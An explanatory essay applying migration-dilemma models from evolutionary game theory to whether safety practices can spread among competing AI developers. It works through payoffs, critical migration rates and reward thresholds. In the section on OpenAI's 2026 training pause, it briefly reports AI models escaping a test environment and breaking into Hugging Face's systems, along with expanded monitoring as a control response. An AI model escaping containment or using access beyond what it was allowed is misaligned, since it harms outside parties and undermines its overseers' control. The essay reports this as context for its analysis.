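# Can cooperation on safety spread between separate groups of AI developers? What spatial prisoner's dilemma models predict

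## What is a migration dilemma, and how could AI developers face one?

A migration dilemma is a problem in evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how behaviours spread through a population when the more successful ones multiply. It arises when a population is split into separate groups, some with members who cooperate and others with only members who would exploit them. Cooperators lose by moving into the exploiting groups, but cooperation cannot spread through the whole population unless they move.

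Physicists described the migration dilemma without AI in mind, but companies that build advanced AI seem to face a similar problem. Adopting a safety practice takes time and money, much of the benefit goes to everyone else, and the first company to adopt it may lose ground to rivals that don't. Whether the similarity extends further depends on the details of the game.

### The game inside one group

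Models of cooperation usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator gives something up to benefit the other player, and a defector gives up nothing. The four possible payoffs are T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The numbers below show what "you" receive and come from *Cooperators overcome migration dilemma through synchronization* (Sadhukhan, Chattopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2022).

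| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 1 | S = −0.1 |
| **You defect** | T = 1.1 | P = 0 |

Defecting yields 0.1 more in either column, so a player who cares only about the payoff defects. Two such players get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. These particular payoffs also fit a game in which a cooperator bears a cost c of 0.1 to give the other player a benefit b of 1.1. The dilemma is mild because the cost is only an eleventh of the benefit. For AI developers, cooperating would mean adopting a costly safety practice and defecting would mean skipping it.

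In evolutionary versions of the game, players don't need to reason. Members of a large group meet at random, play, and occasionally copy someone who is doing better. The cooperator share, x, is the fraction of the group that cooperates. When x is one half, a cooperator earns 0.45 per meeting on average and a defector earns 0.55. When x is nine tenths, they earn 0.89 and 0.99. A defector always earns 0.1 more, so copying favours defection and x gradually falls to zero. Each member who switches to defection gains a little, but the group's average payoff, which equals x with these numbers, also falls to zero.

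Members of a real population rarely all interact with one another, so modellers place them on networks. In some models, each point of the network is a single player who plays only with its neighbours, and cooperators can survive by clustering. In others, each point is a whole group, and members move between linked groups. The migration dilemma arises in this second kind of model.

### Where the dilemma comes in

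Sadhukhan and colleagues coined the term "migration dilemma" for the following situation. Every group in a population plays the prisoner's dilemma, and eventually only defectors are left. Someone then picks a few groups at random and rewards any cooperator there who meets a defector. The reward is large enough that a cooperator gets a higher payoff from meeting a defector than from meeting another cooperator. Cooperators can then persist alongside defectors in the rewarded groups.

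A cooperator in a rewarded group is clearly better off staying there than moving to an unrewarded group. If it moves, it gives up the reward and earns −0.1 from every defector it meets, while each of those defectors earns 1.1. But if every cooperator stays, the unrewarded groups never change, and the cooperators remain surrounded by defectors who may come in and exploit them. A related paper, *Amplitude death in coupled replicator map lattice* (2021), describes the same dilemma, in which cooperators fear exploitation in a group full of defectors, but cooperation cannot take hold across the network without migration.

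In a migration dilemma, a cooperator's behaviour is fixed and it chooses only where to be. This differs from the tragedy of the commons, in which people choose how much of a shared resource to use and overuse it because each gains by taking more.

Migration in the model is random, and cooperators and defectors move at the same rate. The dilemma is worded as a choice (cooperators "would not want to migrate"), but individuals in the model don't decide whether to move. Sadhukhan and colleagues note this when they contrast their model with earlier work in which individuals do decide. They find that with enough random migration, cooperators come to make up about half of every group, even when only one group in ten offers the reward. This shows what happens if cooperators are moved whether or not they want to be, rather than how to persuade a reluctant cooperator to move. A company can choose whether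 to adopt a safety practice ahead of its rivals, so it is not clear that the finding applies to it.

### What "synchronised" means

Sadhukhan and colleagues credit synchronisation for the spread of cooperation. Groups are synchronised when they have the same share of cooperators at the same time, whether that share is 50% or zero. Synchronisation therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation. They note that when every group plays the plain prisoner's dilemma, the synchronised state has no cooperators in any group.

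Modellers also use the term "synchronous updating", which means that at each time step the computer calculates the next state of every group at once. The model does this from the first step, when the groups may still have very different shares of cooperators, so synchronous updating doesn't show that the groups have become similar.

In everyday speech, people who synchronise their actions have usually agreed to do so. In AI, whether companies acting alike have made an agreement is now a live legal question. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. An antitrust suit later that month alleged that the companies had coordinated to slow AI down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Similar statements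 on the same day are compatible with an agreement, but also with four companies reacting to the same news and to each other. Either way, the statements would not be synchrony in the physicists' sense, which concerns what members of a group do, because endorsing a slower pace is not yet a safety practice.

### Two ways for developers to be linked

AI developers compete for the same customers and investors, so when one company delays, others can gain an advantage. They also affect one another through exchange, when staff change employers or one company adopts a practice another has published.

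The migration model represents only exchange between groups, not competition. Members move between groups, and the migration rate, ε, is how much weight other groups' members have in determining a group's next state. When ε is zero, the groups are decoupled. Developers might be decoupled in this sense and still compete fiercely, or copy each other constantly while barely competing.

Ideas can spread between AI developers without anyone changing jobs. In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a safety framework, a policy for testing its most capable models and managing their severe risks. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes a more recent example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the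 company was committing on its own to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, with badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" on social media and said OpenAI would do the same, though this is a promise rather than a practice.

### Two readings of the model

To apply the model to AI, one has to decide what a group is. There are two natural candidates.

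| In the model | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Group | One developer | Developers sharing a market or jurisdiction |
| Members | Its teams or staff | The developers, or the systems they deploy |
| Cooperator | A team or employee doing costly safety work | A developer, or a system, with a costly safety practice |
| Migration | Staff moving between companies | Developers, systems or practices moving between markets |

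AI developers could face something close to the original migration dilemma when engineers choose where to work. A careful engineer who joined a careless company would spend time on tests while her new colleagues got ahead by shipping faster, so she may prefer to stay where people value her work. If every careful engineer reasons this way, the careless company stays careless.

The model's games take place only inside groups, but people who worry about AI development usually see the dilemma as one between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the standard account, that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international way of pacing development,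 and they acknowledged that slowing down alone was too risky for any lab.

Reading A leaves out this rivalry, which is the most important part of the problem. With the payoffs above, a company full of cooperators earns an average of 1, a company full of defectors earns 0, and the second company cannot take customers from the first. If the AI industry worked this way, the careful companies would be the richest and there would be much less to worry about.

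Under Reading B, developers play against each other inside a group, so the model can represent their rivalry. A developer with expensive safeguards would then face a migration dilemma when it considered entering a market where its rivals had none.

Reading B is the better of the two, but it is an imperfect fit. Sadhukhan and colleagues assume that each group has a practically infinite number of members, which lets them ignore chance. In a market with four leading developers, the share of cooperators can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and one company's decision can move it by 25 points. Counting deployed systems instead of companies makes the groups large, but then a single company decides for thousands of "members" at once. The model also leaves out competition between groups, although developers in different markets do compete. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that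 slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

Both readings also assume that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which may not hold. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that AI development often has winner-takes-most dynamics, which increase the temptation to skip safety precautions. But they also argue that many of the worst risks may fall first on the developer itself and its immediate users, unlike the risks of a nuclear arsenal. If enough of the harm falls on the developer that skipped precautions, T drops below R. A developer then does worse by undercutting a careful rival than by matching it, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. They add that development need not be a race, since several kinds of AI system may coexist in different niches and companies may share safety tests.

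### A developer that paid first

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, provided an example in August 2026. In July, its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring of models at work, which took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays"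 to its research.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued only days earlier that its safeguards were solid enough to make a pause unnecessary, and that OpenAI would not pass the cost of the monitoring on to customers. The timing was commercially awkward for OpenAI. It had taken in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some of its investors were disappointed, Liu (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", OpenAI's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

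OpenAI only roughly fits the role of a cooperator bearing the cost c here, and Anthropic only roughly fits that of a defector. OpenAI was partly protecting itself, since a company whose models break into other firms has plenty of selfish reasons to stop them. Anthropic maintained that it already had adequate safeguards, which is different from skipping them. Outsiders also cannot easily tell a safety pause from a training run that was going badly, and Liu found online commenters who suspected the latter. The case does show that the costs are real and that a developer will sometimes accept them before its main rival does.

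Anthropic's policy shows the limits of such willingness. The company says it put one earlier tier of safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs", but it now makes no promise to adopt the more demanding measures alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company did not weaken any safeguard it already had. It replaced some promises about the future with commitments that bind it only if rivals do something comparable. For instance, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with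 a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models until it can.

That is how a player who can choose responds to a migration dilemma, by offering to move once the others have moved. Players in the physicists' model cannot make such an offer, so for the analogy to hold, something in the AI industry has to play the role of the model's random migration. In the unrewarded groups, cooperators keep losing to defectors, and their share is maintained only because new cooperators keep arriving. The counterpart would be a developer that is always under pressure to drop its safety testing but keeps it because new staff or rivals' published methods keep bringing it back. The reward would also need a counterpart, perhaps a government or a large customer that makes up a careful developer's losses when a careless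 one undercuts it. And skipping safety testing would have to be to a developer's advantage whatever its rivals did, since otherwise developers would have reason enough to adopt it without migration or rewards.

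## How does cooperation spread between groups in the original model?

Sadhukhan and colleagues (*Physical Review Research*, 2021) wanted to know whether a few rewarded groups could supply the rest with cooperators. Their model has 100 groups arranged in a ring, so each group has two neighbours.

The model represents each group by its cooperator share, x, so the state of the whole model is a list of 100 shares. One equation updates the list at each step. It has one part for the game inside the group and another for migration.

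### The game inside a group

Mutual cooperation always gives each player R = 1 and mutual defection gives P = 0, so T and S alone determine which game a group plays. Members meet at random, and a share x of them cooperate. A cooperator gets 1 when it meets another cooperator and S when it meets a defector, for an average of x + (1 − x)S. A defector gets T when it meets a cooperator and 0 when it meets another defector, for an average of Tx. The cooperators' lead is the difference, S + (1 − S − T)x, which is negative when defectors do better.

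The share at the next step, before any migration, is

f(x) = x + x(1 − x)[S + (1 − S − T)x]

The term in square brackets is the cooperators' lead. The factor x(1 − x) is largest in an evenly split group and zero in one where everyone behaves the same way, because members change only by copying someone who behaves differently. A group with no cooperators therefore stays that way until some arrive from outside.

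The unrewarded groups play the same prisoner's dilemma as before (T = 1.1 and S = −0.1), so cooperators always earn 0.1 less than defectors. In a group that starts evenly split, the share of cooperators falls to 47.5% after one step and to less than 1% after about 45 steps.

The rewarded groups play the leader game, which is any game with T > S > R > P. Sadhukhan and colleagues chose T = 8 and S = 7. If both players are cooperating and one switches to defection, she raises her own payoff to 8 and the other player's to 7, which is why game theorists call her a leader. The cooperators' lead is now 7 − 14x. It is positive when fewer than half the members cooperate and negative when more than half do, so the rarer behaviour always has the higher payoff.

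The formula gives the following cooperator shares for two groups that start at 10% and receive no migrants.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Leader game | 10% | 60.4% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 42.5% | 68.2% |

The leader game raises S to 7 and T to 8, whereas a reward for cooperators who meet defectors would raise only S and leave T at 1.1. *Amplitude death in coupled replicator map lattice* includes a game with only that reward, a bonus of 1.15 that raises S to 1.05. By the formula above, a group playing that game would settle at about 91% cooperators. With T = 8 and S = 7, the share of cooperators never settles, which is why Sadhukhan and colleagues chose those values.

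### Where the chaos comes from

The leader game's jumps are chaotic in the mathematical sense. *The Explanatory Relevance of Nash Equilibrium* (Wagner, 2013) uses a standard definition in which a chaotic process follows a fixed rule, never falls into a repeating cycle, and is extremely sensitive to where it starts. If the leader-game group in the table had started at 10.1% instead of 10%, its share would have differed by less than one point at step 5, but by step 11 the two versions would be at about 64% and 90%. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast such gaps grow, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. Here it is about 0.49, so a small gap grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step on average.

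The cause is overshooting. At 10% cooperators, cooperating has such a higher payoff than defecting that half the group switches to cooperating at once. Cooperators are then in the majority and defecting has the higher payoff, so many switch back. If members revised their behaviour a few at a time, the share of cooperators would move smoothly to one half and stay there.

Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, studied the same update rule and found that chaos needs both separate time steps and large payoffs. When they kept T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, the range that most studies use, the shares always settled down. But if payoffs are too large, the formula produces shares below zero or above 100%. Pandit, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2017), in *Weight of fitness deviation governs strict physical chaos in replicator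 dynamics*, derived the range of payoffs that avoids this. When T = S + 1, as in this leader game, the limit under their conditions is S = 8, so S = 7 is fairly close to it. They also point out that multiplying every payoff by the same number can be like waiting longer between updates, so that more payoff accumulates before anyone reacts.

The chaos depends as much on the timing of members' decisions as on the game they play. Wagner notes that simultaneous revision is unrealistic for some applications. It is probably unrealistic for AI developers, who change their safety practices at different times.

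### Adding migration

A group's share at the next step is a weighted average of what its own game produces and what arrives from two other groups:

next share = (1 − ε) × f(x) + ε × (average share of the two source groups)

At a migration rate of 1, a group's own game has no effect at all.

The rewiring probability, p, determines where migrants come from. At each step, a group receives them from its two neighbours with probability 1 − p, and from two other groups picked at random with probability p. Random links last only one step, after which the model returns to the original ring and draws again. With p = 0.5, about half the groups receive migrants from randomly picked groups at each step.

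### The critical migration rate

Suppose for now that all 100 groups play the leader game. Cooperators and defectors earn the same when the lead is zero, which happens at x∗ = S/(S + T − 1) = 7/14 = 0.5. A group exactly at this balance point stays there, but the point is stable only if a group slightly off it returns.

A group on its own doesn't settle at the balance point, because small deviations grow. Each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope of f at the balance point, f′(x∗), which for these games equals 1 − S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1), or 1 − 49/14 = −2.5. A group one point above the balance lands 2.5 points below it, then about 6 points above, and the swings keep growing until they become chaotic.

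Migration can damp these swings. If d is a group's deviation from the balance point, its next deviation is approximately

(1 − ε) × f′(x∗) × d + ε(1 − p) × (neighbours' average deviation) + εp × (random groups' average deviation)

Sadhukhan and colleagues drop the last term because randomly chosen groups are as likely to be above the balance point as below it. They then treat any pattern of deviations around the ring as a sum of waves. One step multiplies each wave by (1 − ε)f′(x∗) + ε(1 − p)cos q, where q is larger for waves that change more sharply from one group to the next. The groups return to the balance point if this multiplier is between −1 and 1 for every wave.

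Because f′(x∗) is negative, the hardest wave to damp is the one in which every second group is above the balance and the others are below (cos q = −1). A group that is above it overshoots downwards, and its neighbours, being below, drag it down further. This wave dies out only if

(1 − ε)|f′(x∗)| + ε(1 − p) < 1

Solving for ε gives the critical migration rate, which ε has to exceed:

ε_crit = (|f′(x∗)| − 1) / (|f′(x∗)| − 1 + p)

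With f′(x∗) = −2.5 and p = 0.5, the minimum migration rate is 1.5/2 = 0.75. It falls to 0.6 if all migrants come from random groups (p = 1) and rises to about 0.94 at p = 0.1. At p = 0 it equals 1, so no usable migration rate is high enough.

A migration rate of 0.75 is very high, since a group's own game supplies only a quarter of its next state and two other groups together supply the rest. Consider a group that plays the prisoner's dilemma, has no cooperators, and keeps receiving migrants from groups that are half cooperators. Its share of cooperators rises to 37.5% in one step and 46% in two, then levels off at about 49%. Selection against cooperators continues but has little effect, because it removes at most 2.5 percentage points per step and that loss has only a quarter of the weight. If each group stands for a market full of AI developers, conditions in two other markets would together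 have to count three times as much as competition at home. The model doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so one can't compare 0.75 directly with, say, an annual rate of staff turnover.

### How far to trust the formula

The derivation follows Sinha's *Random Coupling of Chaotic Maps leads to Spatiotemporal Synchronisation*. Sinha studied rings of 10 to 1,000 chaotic units, without any game theory. Units linked only to their neighbours never settled at a common fixed value, but with any amount of random rewiring they could, if the coupling strength (the equivalent of ε) was high enough. The formula worked well for small p. At p = 1, where the dropped term matters most, it gave a threshold of 0.5, compared with about 0.62 in Sinha's simulations. For the leader game, the simulations in *Amplitude death in coupled replicator map lattice* agree well with the formula across values of p, even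 when half the groups play the prisoner's dilemma.

Random links that changed at every step were also better at producing a common state than lasting links between the same few partners. When Sinha drew the links once and left them in place, the threshold at p = 1 rose to roughly 0.75 for rings of 10 units and 0.85 for rings of 100.

The order of events matters even more. In the model, migration uses each group's share of cooperators from before the current round of the game. Suppose all 100 groups play the leader game, with 40% cooperators and a migration rate of 0.75. The game alone would raise the share to 73.6%, but the old 40% gets three quarters of the weight, so the share rises only to 48.4% and reaches about one half within a few steps. If the groups instead played first and exchanged members afterwards, they would all be at 73.6% when the exchange took place. Migration would then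 change nothing, and the groups would keep jumping chaotically in unison.

Sadhukhan and colleagues discuss this alternative order in an appendix and note that the two versions are nearly the same when selection is weak. In the leader game, selection is very strong. Their choice has a practical advantage over the simplest textbook form of migration, because a weighted average of shares always stays between 0 and 100%. But it also means that part of the stability at one half comes from averaging each step with the one before.

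### What the simulations found

The formula applies only when every group plays the leader game. For mixtures, Sadhukhan and colleagues relied mainly on simulation. They assigned each group the leader game with probability φ, the rewarded share, and the prisoner's dilemma otherwise. They ran the model for 2,000 steps, varied φ and ε from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.01, and averaged the cooperator shares over 64 runs. They also checked that the number of groups made no important difference.

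The original model's measure of synchronisation also appears in Wang, Du and colleagues (2016), *Synchronous slowing down in coupled logistic maps via random network topology*. It represents each group's share as a clock hand of length 1, with 0% at twelve, 25% at three and 50% at six. The measure is the length of the average of all 100 hands. It is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they point evenly in all directions. It can't distinguish 0% from 100%, because both are at twelve on the clock.

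When every group played the leader game with p = 0.5, the shares were scattered at low migration rates and converged to one half once the migration rate ε passed 0.75.

In the mixtures with φ = 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the prisoner's dilemma groups started with few cooperators or none. Their cooperator shares rose with the migration rate, and above a rate of about 0.75 the shares in all the groups, rewarded or not, were close to one half. In some runs the average share at the start was about one in 100,000. In a separate run with φ = 0.2, Sadhukhan and colleagues followed one group of each kind for 10,000 steps, after discarding the first 2,000. At higher migration rates, the cooperator shares in the two groups varied over almost the same range, around one half.

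"About half" hides a small difference between the mixtures. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate the final share by assuming that all groups have the same x and that the two games pull on it in proportion to how common they are:

x = φ × f(x in the leader game) + (1 − φ) × f(x in the prisoner's dilemma)

With the original model's payoffs, the estimated share of cooperators is x = 0.5 − (1 − φ)/(140φ), where φ is the share of groups that are rewarded. This gives 49.7% cooperators when φ is 0.7, 48.3% when it is 0.3 and 43.6% when it is 0.1. The estimate matched simulations at a migration rate of 0.9 for three different values of p. A small share of rewarded groups is enough because the leader game gives cooperators a much larger advantage than defectors have in unrewarded groups. At 43.6% cooperators, the cooperators' payoff advantage in a rewarded group is about 0.9, while the defectors' advantage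 in an unrewarded group is 0.1, so one rewarded group offsets nine unrewarded ones. On this estimate, cooperation fails only when fewer than about 1.4% of groups are rewarded.

When half the members of a prisoner's dilemma group cooperate, they are all much better off than they were with no cooperators, and they would be better off still if everyone cooperated. In a leader-game group, by contrast, the average payoff is 4 when half the members cooperate and only 1 when all of them do, because the high payoffs come from cooperators and defectors meeting each other.

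Cooperation did not spread in this way when migrants came only from neighbouring groups. Sadhukhan and colleagues set p to zero and tried φ = 0.7 and φ = 0.1. In both cases, most groups had far fewer than 50% cooperators at every migration rate, and the groups never settled into a common state. (The caption to these plots gives p as 0.5, but the text says zero, which fits the results.) Distance is part of the problem, because without random migrants cooperation has to pass through each group in turn. In a long line of unrewarded groups with ε = 0.75 and few cooperators, the model's equation implies that the share of cooperators falls by a little under a quarter with each group further from the source.

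### Other games and another way of copying

Sadhukhan and colleagues repeated the simulations with two other games in the rewarded groups. In the battle of the sexes, S is the highest payoff, so a cooperator who meets a defector gets more than the defector (they used T = 6.45 and S = 6.60). In chicken, where T > R > S > P, a cooperator does better against another cooperator than against a defector, but cooperating with a defector is still better than defecting. In both games, as in the leader game, the rarer behaviour earns a higher payoff.

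Pandit and colleagues found no chaos in Chicken with R = 1 and P = 0 as long as the shares stayed between 0 and 100%. To produce chaos, Sadhukhan and colleagues therefore took T = 1.27 and S = 0.27 and multiplied all four payoffs by 25. Multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the players' incentives in a single meeting, but it makes the group react 25 times as strongly.

With p = 0.5, the critical migration rates were 0.73 for chicken and 0.67 for the battle of the sexes, close to the leader game's 0.75. Above these rates, unless φ was very low, the average share was near the rewarded game's balance point, which is 50% for chicken and 55% for the battle of the sexes. The chicken result is more useful for thinking about safety because it shows that cooperators don't have to do better against defectors than against each other. But all three games were chaotic, so these checks can't show whether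 a less chaotic rewarded game would work as well.

The last check changed how members copy each other. In the imitative-logit rule, a member looks at someone else at random and copies them with a probability that rises exponentially with that person's payoff, and otherwise looks at another person, and so on until it has copied somebody. A parameter β controls how much payoffs matter. As Wagner explains, a low β gives slow adjustment much like the original update, while with a very high β nearly everyone switches at once to whatever currently pays best. The next share is

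x / [x + (1 − x)e^(β × defectors' lead)]

Sadhukhan and colleagues set β to 13 and used a leader game with T = 1.4 and S = 1.27. These payoffs are much closer to the prisoner's dilemma than T = 8 and S = 7, and the chaos comes from how sharply members respond to them. This sharp response also makes the unrewarded groups harsher for cooperators. In a prisoner's dilemma group, a rare cooperator type shrinks by 10% per step under the original rule and by about 73% under this one.

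The groups still synchronised with cooperators present. The critical migration rate was about 0.8 with p = 0.5, and as φ approached 1, the groups' common share of cooperators approached 76%, the balance point of this leader game. The figure of one half therefore results from the payoffs T = 8 and S = 7, and a different reward can raise or lower cooperation.

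## Is it synchrony, mixing or reward that makes cooperation spread?

Sadhukhan and colleagues attribute the spread of cooperation to synchronisation, but their model also has groups that reward cooperators, chaos in those groups, a high migration rate and random links. The same three physicists varied most of these in a sequel, *Amplitude death in coupled replicator map lattice*. ("Amplitude death" means that linked oscillators bring one another to a standstill.) Their results, and some arithmetic on their equations, suggest that cooperation spreads mainly because of the reward.

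### Cooperation without chaos or random links

The sequel compares four leader games. A group's balance point is one half in all of them, but a group on its own overshoots that point more when the payoffs are larger. The critical migration rates apply when the rewiring probability is 0.5 and every group plays the same leader game.

| S | T | A rewarded group on its own | Critical migration rate |
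|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | settles at one half | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | alternates between two shares | 0.5 |
| 6.3 | 7.3 | cycles through four shares | 0.7 |
| 7 | 8 | is chaotic | 0.75 |

When the physicists mixed these groups with prisoner's dilemma groups that had few or no cooperators, all four games raised cooperation in the unrewarded groups, provided that random migration was strong enough. So chaos isn't needed and, if anything, is an obstacle, because the critical rate is how much migration it takes to stop the chaos in the rewarded groups, and groups that aren't chaotic need no migration for that.

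The critical rate is also a poor guide to how many cooperators an unrewarded group will have. Suppose cooperators always make up half of the migrants reaching such a group. By the model's equation, the group's share of cooperators levels off at about 5% when the migration rate is 0.01, 31% when it is 0.1 and 49% when it is 0.75. The share rises smoothly with the migration rate, with no threshold at 0.75.

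In the simulations, more synchrony also does not always mean more cooperation. When very few groups are rewarded, the groups are almost perfectly synchronised at every migration rate, because nearly all of them are full of defectors. With more rewarded groups and less migration, the average share of cooperators can be close to one half while the groups are poorly synchronised, with some far above that average and others far below it.

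Sadhukhan and colleagues anticipate the objection that their result is trivial because leader-game groups always contain some cooperators, so a steady flow of migrants from them is bound to keep some cooperators everywhere else. They reply that without random migration and synchrony, cooperators would not make up a substantial part of every group at all times. This is a reasonable argument that synchrony makes cooperation more even. But their evidence is a simulation without random links in which each group had only two neighbours, so it doesn't show whether randomness itself matters or only how many groups migrants can reach.

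Cooperation seems to spread because of how far each group's connections reach. In the sequel, each group has more neighbours and there are no random links. For the chaotic leader game, the stability condition gives a critical migration rate of 1 with two neighbours, about 0.77 with four and about 0.70 with ten. Beyond roughly ten, adding neighbours makes almost no difference. The simulation results are consistent with this, even when half the groups play the prisoner's dilemma. A wider neighbourhood, like random links, shortens the route that cooperators have to travel.

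### How much reward is enough

The averaging equation from the original paper, which estimates the cooperator share under strong migration, also shows how large a reward has to be. It balances the cooperators' lead in the rewarded groups against the defectors' lead in the others:

φ(7 − 14x) = 0.1(1 − φ)

When cooperators are very rare, x is close to zero, so they multiply if 7φ is greater than 0.1(1 − φ), which gives the threshold of 1.4%.

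The condition has a simpler form. A cooperator who meets a defector loses 0.1 in an unrewarded group, so a payoff of 7 amounts to a reward of 7.1. Rare cooperators increase if

φ × reward > c

where c is the cost of cooperating, here 0.1. In words, the reward must exceed the cost when averaged over all groups, including those that pay nothing. Neither paper states this rule or gives the figures below, but they follow from the equation. The last row is the sequel's game with a bonus for cooperators only.

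| Rewarded game | Reward | Smallest rewarded share that works | Cooperators if 10% of groups are rewarded | If 20% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 7, T = 8 | 7.1 | 1.4% | 44% | 47% | 49% |
| S = 2, T = 3 | 2.1 | 4.8% | 28% | 40% | 48% |
| S = 1.05, T = 1.1 | 1.15 | 8.7% | 13% | 57% | 83% |

According to the sequel, cooperation among the unrewarded groups settles near one half with all four leader games, even when only a tenth of the groups are rewarded. For the gentlest of the four games, in the middle row, the equation gives a level well below one half.

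In the bottom row, once more than about one group in six is rewarded, the smallest reward produces the most cooperation. The two games with larger rewards also raise the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, from 1.1 to 3 or 8, so defectors receive much of the extra money that was meant to discourage defection.

Sadhukhan and colleagues write that altruism is "mildly incentivized", and the sequel uses "very mildly". That fairly describes how few groups need the reward, but it is a strange way to describe a reward that is 71 times the cost of cooperating and more than six times the benefit a cooperator gives. Even the reward of 1.15 is slightly larger than that benefit, so whoever paid it would spend more on each act of cooperation than the act was worth to the defector who benefited.

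Smaller rewards can work if more groups have them. A reward of 0.5 in a quarter of the groups averages 0.125 across all groups, just above the cost, and the equation gives 20% cooperators. The rewarded game is then chicken rather than a leader game.

### When mixing does harm

Population geneticists have studied a similar problem for much longer, with gene variants in place of cooperators and habitats in place of groups. According to Bürger (2013), in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, separate populations evolve almost as one when migration is strong and selection is weak. Each variant's success then depends on its advantage averaged over all the habitats. The averaging equation rests on the same idea.

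A variant that does well in only a few places survives there more easily when there is less migration. Bürger proves this for a standard model in which some individuals stay at home and the rest enter a common pool of migrants, but he warns that it doesn't hold for every pattern of migration. If some habitats keep more of their members at home than others, reducing migration from just one habitat can eliminate a variant that would otherwise survive.

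The same thing can happen to cooperators. Suppose only 5% of groups offer the reward of 1.15, which is too few for cooperators to survive under complete mixing. If each group draws its migrants from the average of all the others, the model's equation implies that cooperators survive at a migration rate of 0.1, making up about two thirds of the population in rewarded groups and 4% elsewhere. Higher rates spread them more evenly across groups, but above about 0.7 they die out everywhere.

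Sadhukhan and colleagues' reward is so large that this problem hardly arises. In a group that offers this reward, rare cooperators multiply eightfold in each round of the game. At a migration rate of 0.75, the group's own game has a quarter of the weight, so cooperators would still double at each step even if every migrant were a defector. A single rewarded group could therefore keep its cooperators, and the 1.4% threshold applies only when mixing is close to complete.

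All this assumes very large groups. Earlier work cited in the sequel found that in small groups, where chance matters, more migration makes cooperators less likely to take over.

### Can migration work without a reward?

Migration between groups doesn't make cooperation spread if cooperators and defectors move at the same rate and nothing happens to them on the way. Bairagya and Chakraborty (2026), in *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, argue this from a model of two groups playing the prisoner's dilemma. Within each group, competition with defectors reduces the share of cooperators. Migration can offset this only if the other group has a larger share of cooperators, which can't be true of both groups. Cooperators therefore disappear, and because a group without cooperators shrinks in this model, the whole population dies out.

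The argument carries over to any number of groups, since no migrants can replenish the group with the largest share.

The sequel nevertheless contains a version in which every group plays the prisoner's dilemma, nobody receives a reward, and everyone ends up cooperating. This version changes the migration term. Ordinarily, the share of cooperators among migrants equals the share in their source group, x. Here it is x raised to a power α, which is larger than x when α is less than 1. With α = 0.2, about 40% of the migrants from a group with 1% cooperators are cooperators.

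Cooperators are thus added in transit. The equation doesn't take them from anywhere, and the source group keeps all of its own. The critical migration rate for full cooperation is

1 / [1 + (1 − α)/(T − R)]

With T − R = 0.1, the critical rate is 0.11 for α = 0.2, 0.33 for α = 0.8 and 0.67 for α = 0.95. At α = 1 no additional cooperators appear and the critical rate is 1, so the effect disappears. The sequel supports a power law by citing research on the growth of cities and on migration between American cities. That research concerns how many people move, but it doesn't explain why cooperators would be over-represented among them, as the model requires. One could imagine a reason (perhaps conscientious engineers change jobs more often), but then the cooperation would result from an assumption about who moves.

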